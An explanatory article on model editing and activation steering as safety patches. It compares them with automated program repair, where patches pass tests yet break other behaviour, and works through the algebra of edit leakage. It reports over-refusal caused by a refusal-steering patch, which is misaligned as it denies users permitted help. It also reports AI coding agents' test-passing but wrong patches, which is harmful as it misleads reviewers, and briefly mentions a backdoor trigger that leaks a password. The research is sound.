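# Do targeted internal patches to language models cause hidden regressions elsewhere?

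## What an internal patch is and what counts as a hidden regression

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The calculation uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, and produces intermediate results, called activations. Training sets the weights through a very long series of small adjustments, so when a finished model gets something wrong, there is no faulty line of code to fix. Developers usually train the model further or put instructions and filters around it. They can also make an internal patch, which is a change to a trained model's weights or activations meant to correct one specified failure.

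In an invented example, a chatbot refuses most dangerous requests but answers the question "How do I build a pipe bomb from parts in a hardware store?" That answer is the target failure, the specific wrong behaviour the patch has to correct. The developer patches the model, asks again and gets a refusal. A customer then asks "How do I build a pipe shelf from parts in a hardware store?" and the chatbot refuses that too. Before the patch, it would have given instructions.

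### Inside a transformer

The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer modifies that vector in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other positions, so that the vector at "bomb" comes to depend on the word "pipe" before it. A feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector and replace nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the whole layer as a sum:

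$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are what the attention block and the feed-forward block (MLP) add to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel that all layers share, and note that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. So a vector that a patch adds at layer 10 is part of the input to layer 11 and can affect all later computation.

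Each neuron in a feed-forward block has an activation $k_j$, a number the model computes for each input, and a write vector $w_j$, which is stored in the weights and is the same for every input. The block multiplies each write vector by its activation, sums the products $k_j w_j$ over all its neurons (plus, in some models, a constant), and adds the total to the residual stream.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found recognisable patterns for every neuron, usually more than one and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to text about military bases, another to text about television shows. A typical input activated between a tenth and a half of the 4,096 neurons in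 a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it. The model was small by today's standards, and newer ones compute $k_j$ differently, but they still add up write vectors. An answer combines the output of hundreds of neurons, each of which also contributes to other answers.

A vector of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and a direction in activation space is an arrow in that space. Some concepts correspond, at least roughly, to such arrows, and the further the activations extend along the arrow, the more strongly the concept is present. To find the direction for refusal, the standard example, a researcher runs the model on a batch of prompts that it refuses and a matched batch that it should answer, averages the activations over each batch, and subtracts the second average from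 the first. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream makes refusals more common, and removing it makes them rarer. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts are directions to be a useful approximation with known exceptions. They also warn that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

### The kinds of patch

The simplest use of an internal patch is to correct an out-of-date fact, such as when a company appoints a new chief executive and the model keeps naming the old one. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), rewrites one such fact at a time. It treats a feed-forward weight matrix as a lookup table. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the vector for the subject serves as the key, a search finds an output vector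 that makes the model give the new answer, and a small change to the matrix then makes the key produce approximately that output. Barez and colleagues sketch a security use of the same technique, in which a hidden trigger makes a web service's model print the administrator's password, and the edit makes the model end its output at that point instead.

Other methods change selected neurons. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ASTRA, a method for repairing models that write computer code. In its running example, a new release of a software library has dropped the parameter `loop` from `wait_for`. A model that learned the old version keeps passing `loop`, and its code fails. ASTRA first locates the tokens where the model ranks the wrong continuation above the right one. It then scores feed-forward neurons by how much each contributes to the choice between the right and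 wrong tokens, and changes only the write vectors of the high-scoring neurons.

Activation steering adds, removes or scales a direction in the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. In the survey's example, a medical chatbot tells a user who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the user says it is probably just stress. To patch this, a developer writes pairs of statements, one holding to an assessment under pressure and one giving way. The average difference between their activations is the steering vector, which the developer adds to the residual stream at every step of the reply. This method would suit the pipe-bomb failure, with the refusal direction as the vector. A careful developer would add the vector only when the activations resemble those on the bomb question. But the shelf question differs from it by a single word, so it could trigger the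 patch too, and the model could refuse to answer.

Removing knowledge is the most ambitious of these aims. A school might want a homework assistant that cannot explain how to make explosives, however a pupil asks. PISCES, a method that Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into components with readable meanings. The method identifies the components that belong to the unwanted topic and reverses their sign in the write vectors that contain them. The survey reports that accuracy on the erased topics fell close to chance while the model kept its general ability.

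ROME, ASTRA and PISCES all make weight edits, which permanently change some of the model's stored numbers. Any copy of the edited weights includes the change. A steering patch exists only in the software that runs the model, so anyone who runs the same weights without that software gets the unpatched model.

Patches are appealing partly because they are fast. Gu and colleagues needed 2.7 seconds per repair on average, across three open code models of roughly one to nine billion weights, and a single correction to a model reaches every tool that depends on it. Safety training takes a lot of computing power and data, as well as access to the training pipeline. Filters need few resources, but they leave the model as it was, and users can remove them once a company has published the weights. The main attraction of patches, though, is probably locality, the property that a patch leaves behaviour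 unrelated to the target failure unchanged. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safety patches, gives this as a reason to prefer a targeted intervention, since further training can be costly and may disturb unrelated behaviour. But locality is a design goal, and a patch that changes few of a model's numbers may still change many of its behaviours.

### Two meanings of "activation patching"

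For most interpretability researchers, activation patching is a diagnostic experiment, not a repair, and it leaves the model unchanged. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of a model. The first uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the activations. The second uses "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component matters for producing the answer. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest.

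Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that an activation patching experiment supports claims only about the sort of prompts it compared. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out the components that deal with the landmark, but not those that respond to the language of the sentence, because both prompts are in English. Copying activations from the intact run into the altered one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary.

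Canesse and colleagues use "activation patching" to mean a repair. Their methods are forms of activation steering that suppress unsafe answers, but the paper they cite for the term, by Zhang and Nanda, describes a diagnostic method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also presents activation patching only as a way to establish causes. "Activation steering" is the clearer name for the repair.

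The confusion arose because diagnosis led to repair. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), copying experiments traced factual recall to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, which made it possible to edit facts directly. However, Gu and colleagues found that in their code models, the neurons that cause a failure are mostly not the best ones to change. They compared the neurons to which standard methods attributed a failure with the neurons best able to carry a correction. Of all the neurons in either group, only 15 to 20 percent were in both.

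### How a patch can be wrong

A patch that turns the pipe-bomb answer into a refusal can still be wrong in two ways, and one patch can easily be wrong in both. It may be an incomplete fix, where the target failure returns on inputs close to the ones the developer tested, such as the same question in French or with a spelling mistake. It may also contain an introduced regression, which is behaviour that was right before the patch and is wrong after it, like the refusal to explain a shelf. Researchers who study how to repair ordinary software make the same distinction.

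Even a simple rewording can expose an incomplete fix. ROME's edits, for example, work in one direction only. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* acknowledges that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. Some changes outside the tested prompt are therefore part of a complete fix. If a patch updates the name of a company's chief executive, the answer to "Who signs the company's annual report?" may have to change too. Deciding what counts as a regression requires a judgement about which answers should have stayed the same and a record of what the model did before the patch. If the chatbot had always refused to discuss pipe shelves, its refusal after the patch would be a fault but not a regression.

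A regression is hidden when the tests used to accept the patch do not show it, even if users notice it at once, as the customer who wanted a shelf did. Suppose the developer had accepted the patch after checking the original question, a hundred other dangerous requests and a general-knowledge exam. The model could do well on all of these. It might even do better than before on the dangerous requests, since a model that refuses too much scores very well on a test that only rewards refusing. Adding one question about shelves to the acceptance tests would expose the same regression, so whether a regression is hidden depends on the tests as much as on the patch.

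Canesse and colleagues tested a situation very close to the invented case. One of their methods was Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which applies a refusal direction only when the activations match a chosen pattern. They applied it to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 50 dangerous questions that the model had answered. For each question, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless questions that shared its structure or its alarming words.

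| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before the patch | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions and their variants refused | 31.2% | 81.5% |
| Harmless neighbouring questions not refused | 97.1% | 70.8% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge | 68.28% | 68.21% |

The fix was incomplete, since the model still didn't refuse almost a fifth of the dangerous prompts. It also introduced regressions, since the share of harmless questions the model refused rose by 26.3 percentage points. The exam score moved by only 0.07 points, so a developer who relied on the exam to detect side effects would have seen almost no sign of them. The harmless questions were designed to resemble the dangerous ones, so the 26-point rise is an estimate of the damage to requests similar to the ones the patch targeted. Most everyday requests are very different, so we can infer little from it about how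 often an ordinary user would be wrongly refused, or about changes on less similar requests that neither test covered.

The patched model now refuses the original pipe-bomb question, but anyone deciding whether to ship the patch also needs to know whether it refuses the same request in other words. They need to know what else changed, both in answers to questions about pipes and hardware stores and in behavior that nobody would think to connect with them, and whether the tests developers usually run would have shown those changes.

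## Evidence from program repair: patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Automated program repair builds tools that fix software bugs without a programmer. Researchers in the field have spent more than a decade studying patches that pass every test but fail in use. They have an advantage over people who patch language models because they can read the changed code. Several teams have read through large collections of patches and counted how many were correct.

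### How a repair tool finds a patch

Many of these tools use a procedure called generate-and-validate. The tool starts with a faulty program and a test suite, which is a set of inputs with checks on how the program handles each one. At least one test fails because of the bug. The others pass, and they check behaviour that the repair should preserve.

GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, is the standard example. It first runs the tests and records which statements each test executes. Any statement that a failing test executes is a candidate for change. GenProg then makes a batch of random patches that delete candidate statements or copy in code from elsewhere in the program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place has probably got it right in another. It applies each patch, runs the tests and scores the result by how many pass. High-scoring patches are more likely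 to go into the next round, where GenProg combines and alters them. The search ends when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

The result is a plausible patch, meaning one that passes every test used to accept it, whether or not it is correct. The tests are the search's only information about what the program is meant to do. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in real software, including the PHP language and the compression program gzip.

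### Most of the accepted patches were wrong

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches that GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, had produced for these bugs.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible, but equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
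| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed only two of the 105 bugs. Most of its patches were accepted without passing the original tests, because the software that ran the tests was faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For PHP, the script that marked the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

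Nearly all of the plausible patches amounted to deleting a piece of the program. Qi and colleagues explain that this often happens when the failing test is the only one that uses a particular feature, because removing the feature gets rid of the failure without making any other test fail. One group of patches left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, the bug was in a check against integer overflow, an arithmetic error that attackers can exploit. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run their own code.

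To show how little GenProg's search had contributed, the team wrote Kali, a tool that can only delete code or force a function to return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

A better test suite did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none, probably because correct patches were mostly not among the changes GenProg could make. Better tests can rule out wrong patches, but they don't expand the set of changes a repair method can make.

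### Tests that the repair tool never saw

The same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the damage more directly. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers built the other mostly with KLEE, a program that analyses code and generates inputs to exercise every branch. They could then have a tool repair a program using one suite and grade the result on the other.

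GenProg found a patch for about 60 percent of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. By construction, each patched program passed all the tests used in the repair, but the median patched program passed 75 percent of the held-out tests. Each assignment had only six to ten held-out tests, so a typical patched program failed about two.

One student's program, meant to return the median of three numbers, shows how this happens. It failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg repaired it against the machine-generated suite. The patch removed part of a correct condition and added a rule that in effect returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the median, so the patched program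 passed all six. On the instructor's suite, the patch fixed the result for 8, 2, 6, but the program now returned 8 as the median of 6, 2, 8 and 2 as the median of 8, 6, 2. The student's original version had got both of those right. The program's score on the instructor's tests fell from six out of seven to five.

The researchers borrow a term from machine learning and call this overfitting: the patch passes the tests but is wrong outside them. The damage depended partly on how good the program was before the repair. The more tests a program already passed, the more likely RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, in the study) was to break held-out tests. GenProg did not follow that trend, but it brought almost no net improvement to programs that already passed most tests, which had little left to fix and a lot of correct behaviour to break.

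Smith and colleagues found no sign that smaller patches are safer. GenProg normally trims its patches to the smallest change that still passes the tests, but its patches overfitted no more when they switched the trimming off. RSRepair makes only one edit per patch, and its median result on held-out tests was 75 percent, the same as GenProg's. Patches overfitted less when the test suites were more complete, and those built against the instructor's suite generalised much better than those built against the machine-generated one. The students' own repairs overfitted about as badly as the tools' did. These were tiny programs written by beginners, so the rates may differ for large ones.

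### Why more tests catch regressions better than incomplete fixes

A low score on held-out tests does not by itself say what kind of fault a patch has. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, separate the two kinds by dividing a program's possible inputs into $I_{bug}$, where the unpatched program is wrong, and $I_{correct}$, where it is right. Write $R$ for the inputs in $I_{bug}$ that a patch repairs, and $B$ for the inputs in $I_{correct}$ that it breaks. Then

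$$\text{incomplete fix: } R \subsetneq I_{bug} \qquad\qquad \text{introduced regression: } B \neq \emptyset$$

A correct patch has $R = I_{bug}$ and an empty $B$.

The study used 224 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real faults in Java software. The repair tool, Nopol, fixes a faulty condition by solving for one that makes all the tests pass. It produced plausible patches for 42 of the bugs, and two of these patches were correct. Of the other 40, 13 were incomplete fixes and 19 introduced regressions, with six patches in both groups. The remaining 14 passed every additional test the researchers had, and only a manual comparison with the developers' own fixes showed that they were wrong.

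Programs such as EvoSuite can generate thousands of inputs for extra tests, but each test also needs the right output, which is harder to get. The usual shortcut is to run the current program and record what it does. Yu and colleagues give the example of a faulty `add` function that subtracts whenever its first argument is 10. For inputs 5 and 5, the recorded output is 10, which makes a good test. For inputs 10 and 8, the recorded output is 2, so any correct patch will fail the test and a patch that preserves the bug will pass it. Without a person or a trusted reference to consult, there is no automatic way to know the right output, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem.

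An earlier version of the study, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017), tried two ways around this problem. With jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, the researchers collected every plausible patch the tool found in two hours and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. This changed the chosen patch in 615 of 810 runs but never replaced a wrong patch with a correct one. In 13 of 30 runs on one bug, it replaced a correct patch with a wrong one that changed less of the program's behaviour. With Nopol, the researchers added the generated tests one at a time and discarded any that left the tool unable to find a patch, since such a test probably contradicted the ones people had written. More than half of the 1,220 runs ended with a different patch, but a correct patch replaced a wrong one for only one bug.

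The 2018 paper shows that, despite this poor result, the generated tests were effective against regressions. They reduced the regressions in 16 of the 19 patches that had them, and in six they removed every regression they could detect. But for incomplete fixes, they made two patches better and two worse. The results differ because the tests take their expected outputs from the old program, which is a reliable reference on $I_{correct}$, where the patch has to preserve its behaviour, but is wrong by definition on $I_{bug}$.

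Tests catch many more overfitting patches when their expected outputs come from a trusted reference. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) took those outputs from the version that human developers had fixed. They ran about 4.5 million generated tests on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had classed as overfitting, but missed more than a quarter. They also exposed ten overfitting patches that earlier researchers had read and judged correct. People reading a patch can also wrongly reject it. Three research groups had each produced the same patch, and one had called it correct, one overfitting and one unknown. Independent annotators had called it overfitting. After an exchange of emails, the two groups that had not accepted the patch agreed that it was correct.

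### Judging a patch by how the program runs

Even without a trusted reference, a bad patch may still be detectable from how it changes the program's execution. In one wrong patch from Defects4J, the bug made a charting library crash when asked to draw an empty chart. The repair tool inserted a line at the top of the drawing function that made it return immediately, which prevented the crash but also stopped the library from drawing anything. The patch passed the tests because they checked only for crashes.

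Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, would reject this patch without looking at any chart. Their method records the sequence of statements a test executes before the patch, $a$, and after it, $b$, and measures how far the two differ:

$$\text{distance}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|\text{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

LCS is the longest sequence of statements that appears in both runs in the same order, so identical runs have distance 0. A correct patch should change the execution of failing tests a lot and that of passing tests very little. The method rejects a patch if any passing test's execution changes by 0.25 or more, or if the largest change among passing tests is at least the average change among failing tests. It also uses newly generated inputs, and labels each as probably passing or probably failing based on the existing test whose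 execution it most resembles.

On 139 patches from six repair tools, the method rejected 62 of the 110 wrong ones and none of the 29 correct ones. Using the original tests alone, it still rejected 54 of the wrong ones. It also rejected 16 of 194 correct patches written by human developers. In ten of those 16 cases, the patch barely changed the program's behaviour but changed how the program produced it, for example by calling another function that does the same job.

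The team also tried judging patches by how much code they changed. To reject the same share of wrong patches this way, they would have had to reject two thirds of the correct ones. The change in the program's execution on inputs that already worked was a far better guide to whether a patch was correct.

### AI-written patches on SWE-bench

GenProg made random edits, while today's AI coding agents draw on what a language model has learned about how software should behave. Plausible but wrong patches have become less common, though they still occur. The best evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. An agent reads the report and changes the code, and the benchmark accepts the change if certain tests pass.

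Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined accepted patches from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's existing tests, 7.8 percent of the accepted patches failed.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write new tests designed to pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6 percent of the accepted patches. A difference is not always a mistake, since many problem reports allow more than one reasonable solution. The researchers checked 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11 percent of all accepted patches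 were incorrect, which inflated the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points.

One of their examples closely resembles the libtiff case. The mathematics library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but under a certain setting it also rejected points with real coordinates. The developers corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch switched it off whenever that setting was active. The library would then accept imaginary coordinates too, a case that no test in the benchmark covered.

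Coding agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the 11 percent should not be read as a current error rate. The weakness in the benchmark does not depend on the agent, though, because both patches pass a test suite that never tries an imaginary coordinate.

### How far the analogy goes

The way wrong patches get accepted in program repair carries over to language models, but these percentages do not. GenProg's five correct patches out of 414 came from random edits to C programs, and a weight edit comes from a quite different kind of search. A developer who tries one steering strength after another and ships the first that gets the test prompts right is doing generate-and-validate by hand. A test made up only of dangerous requests would miss the over-refusal that Canesse and colleagues measured with CAST, much as a test suite that hardly uses a feature misses its deletion.

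The asymmetry that Yu and colleagues found should also carry over to language models. For requests unrelated to the target failure, a developer can record the unpatched model's answers to any number of prompts and check whether they change after the patch. For paraphrases and translations of the failing request, the old answers are wrong, and someone has to decide what should replace them. That is easy when the right response is always a refusal, but harder when the patch updates a fact with consequences for other facts. The finding about nearly correct programs is a further warning, because a model that companies already sell does most things acceptably, so a patch could damage many behaviors that work.

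Models also differ from programs in other ways, most of which make bad patches harder to detect. A programmer who sees a drawing function that returns on its first line can reject the patch in seconds, but a weight edit is only a set of changed numbers. Interpretability tools can sometimes show what a neuron or direction is associated with, but they don't list the inputs whose outputs will change. There is also usually no corrected copy of the model to compare with, whereas the SWE-bench study and the work on Defects4J both relied on a fix by human developers.

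Programs also have parts that a given input never reaches. If an input does not execute the changed statement, the patch almost certainly cannot affect the result, so Yu and colleagues could concentrate their generated tests on the files that a patch had touched. There is no similar guarantee for a transformer, because every token passes through every layer and the same neurons contribute to many different answers. A conditional method such as CAST restores some separation, but activations can match its pattern more or less closely.

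Finally, a program's test usually passes or fails, while a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations. Most of GenProg's bugs had a single failing test, so its score gave almost no sign of whether a candidate patch was getting closer to a fix. Someone who edits a model can measure the probability of the wrong answer and adjust the model's weights to lower it, which probably makes plausible patches much easier to find. But a test that looks only at the most likely answer can miss damage to the probabilities. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of a correct answer from 95 percent to 60. The test still passes, but a chatbot that picks its answers at random according to those probabilities will now be wrong four times in ten. A developer who compares the probabilities before and after the patch would see the drop.

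## Theory: why a small edit reaches other behaviour

For a single weight matrix, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of an edit on the matrix's output for every possible input. They show which other behaviours the edit will disturb most, and why protecting some of them can make the damage to others worse. But the algebra covers only that matrix's output, which passes through many more layers before the model produces a word.

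### How ROME's edit moves every other output

ROME treats one matrix in a feed-forward block, $W$, as a lookup table, or memory. The columns of $W$ are the block's write vectors. Its input, the list of the block's neuron activations, is the key $k$, and its output $Wk$ is the value.

Suppose a developer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ROME gets the key $k_*$ by running the model on the name after each of 50 short random openings and averaging the neuron activations at the name's last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when $v_*$ replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same sort of thing.

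The edited matrix $\hat W$ has to satisfy $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Infinitely many matrices do, and ROME picks the one that disturbs existing memories least. Let the columns of $K$ be keys the model already uses, and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME's developers assume that $W$ is the least-squares fit to these pairs and minimise the same error again, $\|\hat W K - V\|^2$, with the new fact as a constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

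$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. The matrix $C$, the uncentred covariance of the keys, records how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together. Since nobody has a full list of the keys, ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and choosing $\Lambda$ so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives the edit:

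$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

To see what this does to any other key $k$, multiply both sides by it:

$$\hat Wk - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The first factor is the full correction, the shift from Seattle to Paris. The fraction is a single number, the leakage at $k$, which depends on how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$ and equals 1 at $k_*$. If the leakage at another landmark's key is 0.3, the edit adds 30 percent of the Seattle-to-Paris shift to that landmark's value. A negative leakage moves the value the opposite way.

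Other facts about the Space Needle are most at risk from the edit. The model processes text from left to right, so when a sentence begins "The Space Needle", the key at the end of the name is the same whether the sentence goes on to give the tower's city, height or architect. These sentences all receive the same shift as the fact the developer meant to change. Their main protection is the penalty in the search for $v_*$, which covers only one way of continuing the sentence.

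Among all matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, ROME's edited matrix has the smallest total squared change in output over the keys used to compute $C$. But that total can be small even when the output changes a lot for a few rare keys.

### A worked example with two neurons

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two entries are enough to show the problem. Let the edited key be $k_*=(1,0)$. Let a second fact have the key $k_1=(0.6,0.8)$, which overlaps with $k_*$, and a third have the key $k_2=(0,1)$, which doesn't.

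If $C$ is the identity matrix, the two neurons are equally active and uncorrelated, and the leakage equals the overlap of the keys, which is 60 percent at $k_1$ and zero at $k_2$.

Now suppose the neurons tend to be active together, with

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*} = (1,\,-0.5)$$

The leakage at $k_1$ is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, and at $k_2$ it is $-0.5$. Keys with two positive entries, like $k_1$, are common in this model, so the edit keeps leakage small at those keys by allowing more at $k_2$.

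A cautious developer might require that the edit not change the output at $k_1$ at all. The row vector $u$ that replaces $(1,-0.5)$ must then satisfy $u\cdot k_*=1$ and $u\cdot k_1=0$. With two neurons, the only solution is $u=(1,-0.75)$, which makes the leakage at $k_2$ minus 75 percent.

| Edit | Leakage at $k_1$ | Leakage at $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, uncorrelated neurons | 60% | 0% |
| ROME, correlated neurons | 20% | −50% |
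| Minimum-norm edit that protects $k_1$ exactly | 0% | −75% |

A developer whose acceptance tests include $k_1$ but not $k_2$ would choose the last edit, which does the most damage at $k_2$. No edit would be possible if both keys were protected, because $k_*$ is a combination of the two, so keeping the outputs at $k_1$ and $k_2$ fixed also fixes the output at $k_*$.

With thousands of neurons, an edit has more directions available. Protecting a list of keys also protects every combination of them, and nearly protects keys close to those combinations. However, each direction added to the list is one the edit can no longer use, so it has to act more strongly along the remaining directions to make the same correction. In the example, the length of $u$ grows from 1 to 1.25 between the first edit and the last. Protecting listed keys can therefore shift damage to unlisted ones, where tests built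 from the list will not find it.

### AlphaEdit and what its guarantee covers

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turned exact protection into a practical method. They take keys for 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and stack them into a matrix $K_0$. Before applying a change $\Delta$ to the weights, they multiply it by a projection matrix $P$ that removes any part that would act on those keys:

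$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The remaining directions, perpendicular to every sampled key, form a null space. To find them, the developer splits $K_0K_0^\top$ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how far the sampled keys extend along it, and keeps only those with an eigenvalue close to zero. This calculation depends only on the sampled keys, so the developer does it once and reuses $P$ for every later edit. If $k_1$ were the only sampled key, the projected edit would have the same pattern of leakage as the last row of the table.

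The guarantee is approximate even for the sampled keys. The keys far outnumber the neurons, so a direction exactly perpendicular to all of them rarely exists. Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, which allows small changes to the facts they set out to preserve.

The guarantee covers only the sampled keys. An edit can work only if $k_*$ has a component in the null space, since the projection would otherwise cancel the edit. The edit will also change the output for any unsampled key whose null-space component lies along the same direction.

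The guarantee also covers only the output of one matrix, and a prompt produces a key at every token. If the edit changes the value at an unprotected token, attention blocks in later layers can carry the effect to the answer. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged had fallen from 89 to 68, though it was still higher than the score of any other method tested on that model.

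### Why keys overlap

ROME's edits could avoid leaking if every fact had a key perpendicular to all the others. But a space with $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and language models appear to represent many more features than that. A feature is any property of the text that the model tracks, such as its language or topic. Storing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition.

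*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored the idea in small networks trained to compress many features into fewer numbers and then recover them. Many features ended up with a fraction of a dimension each. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same type of network and separates the cases by how many features it represents. If the network compresses its input to $m$ numbers, up to $m$ features can be perpendicular, and beyond $m$ some have to overlap. Overlapping features seldom interfere because only a few features are active on any one input.

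Overlap from superposition alone can be slight. For $n$ features of equal length in $m$ dimensions, a standard bound on the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is

$$\text{overlap} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the leakage is 3 percent. If the features are spread evenly, superposition should cause faint leakage onto a very large number of unrelated behaviours. Leakage of 60 percent probably has another cause, such as two facts being about similar things.

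Researchers also disagree about whether superposition affects ROME's keys at all. The keys are made of neuron activations. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition only in the residual stream, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Changing the architecture of an old image model, while keeping its size and training data the same, made at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron writes two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

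Keys can overlap even if all of these researchers are right. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Writing "John" is a single, easily understood function, but if a developer changed the neuron's write vector to correct an answer about hacking tools, an answer about the Bible could change too.

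Models also use many neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error within 2.9 percent of its normal level. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as model size increased, while the number needed grew about twentyfold. If two unrelated tokens each used a random fifth of the neurons, about a fifth of the neurons used for one would also be used for the other. Their contributions to the overlap could partly cancel, since activations can be negative, but they would be unlikely to cancel exactly.

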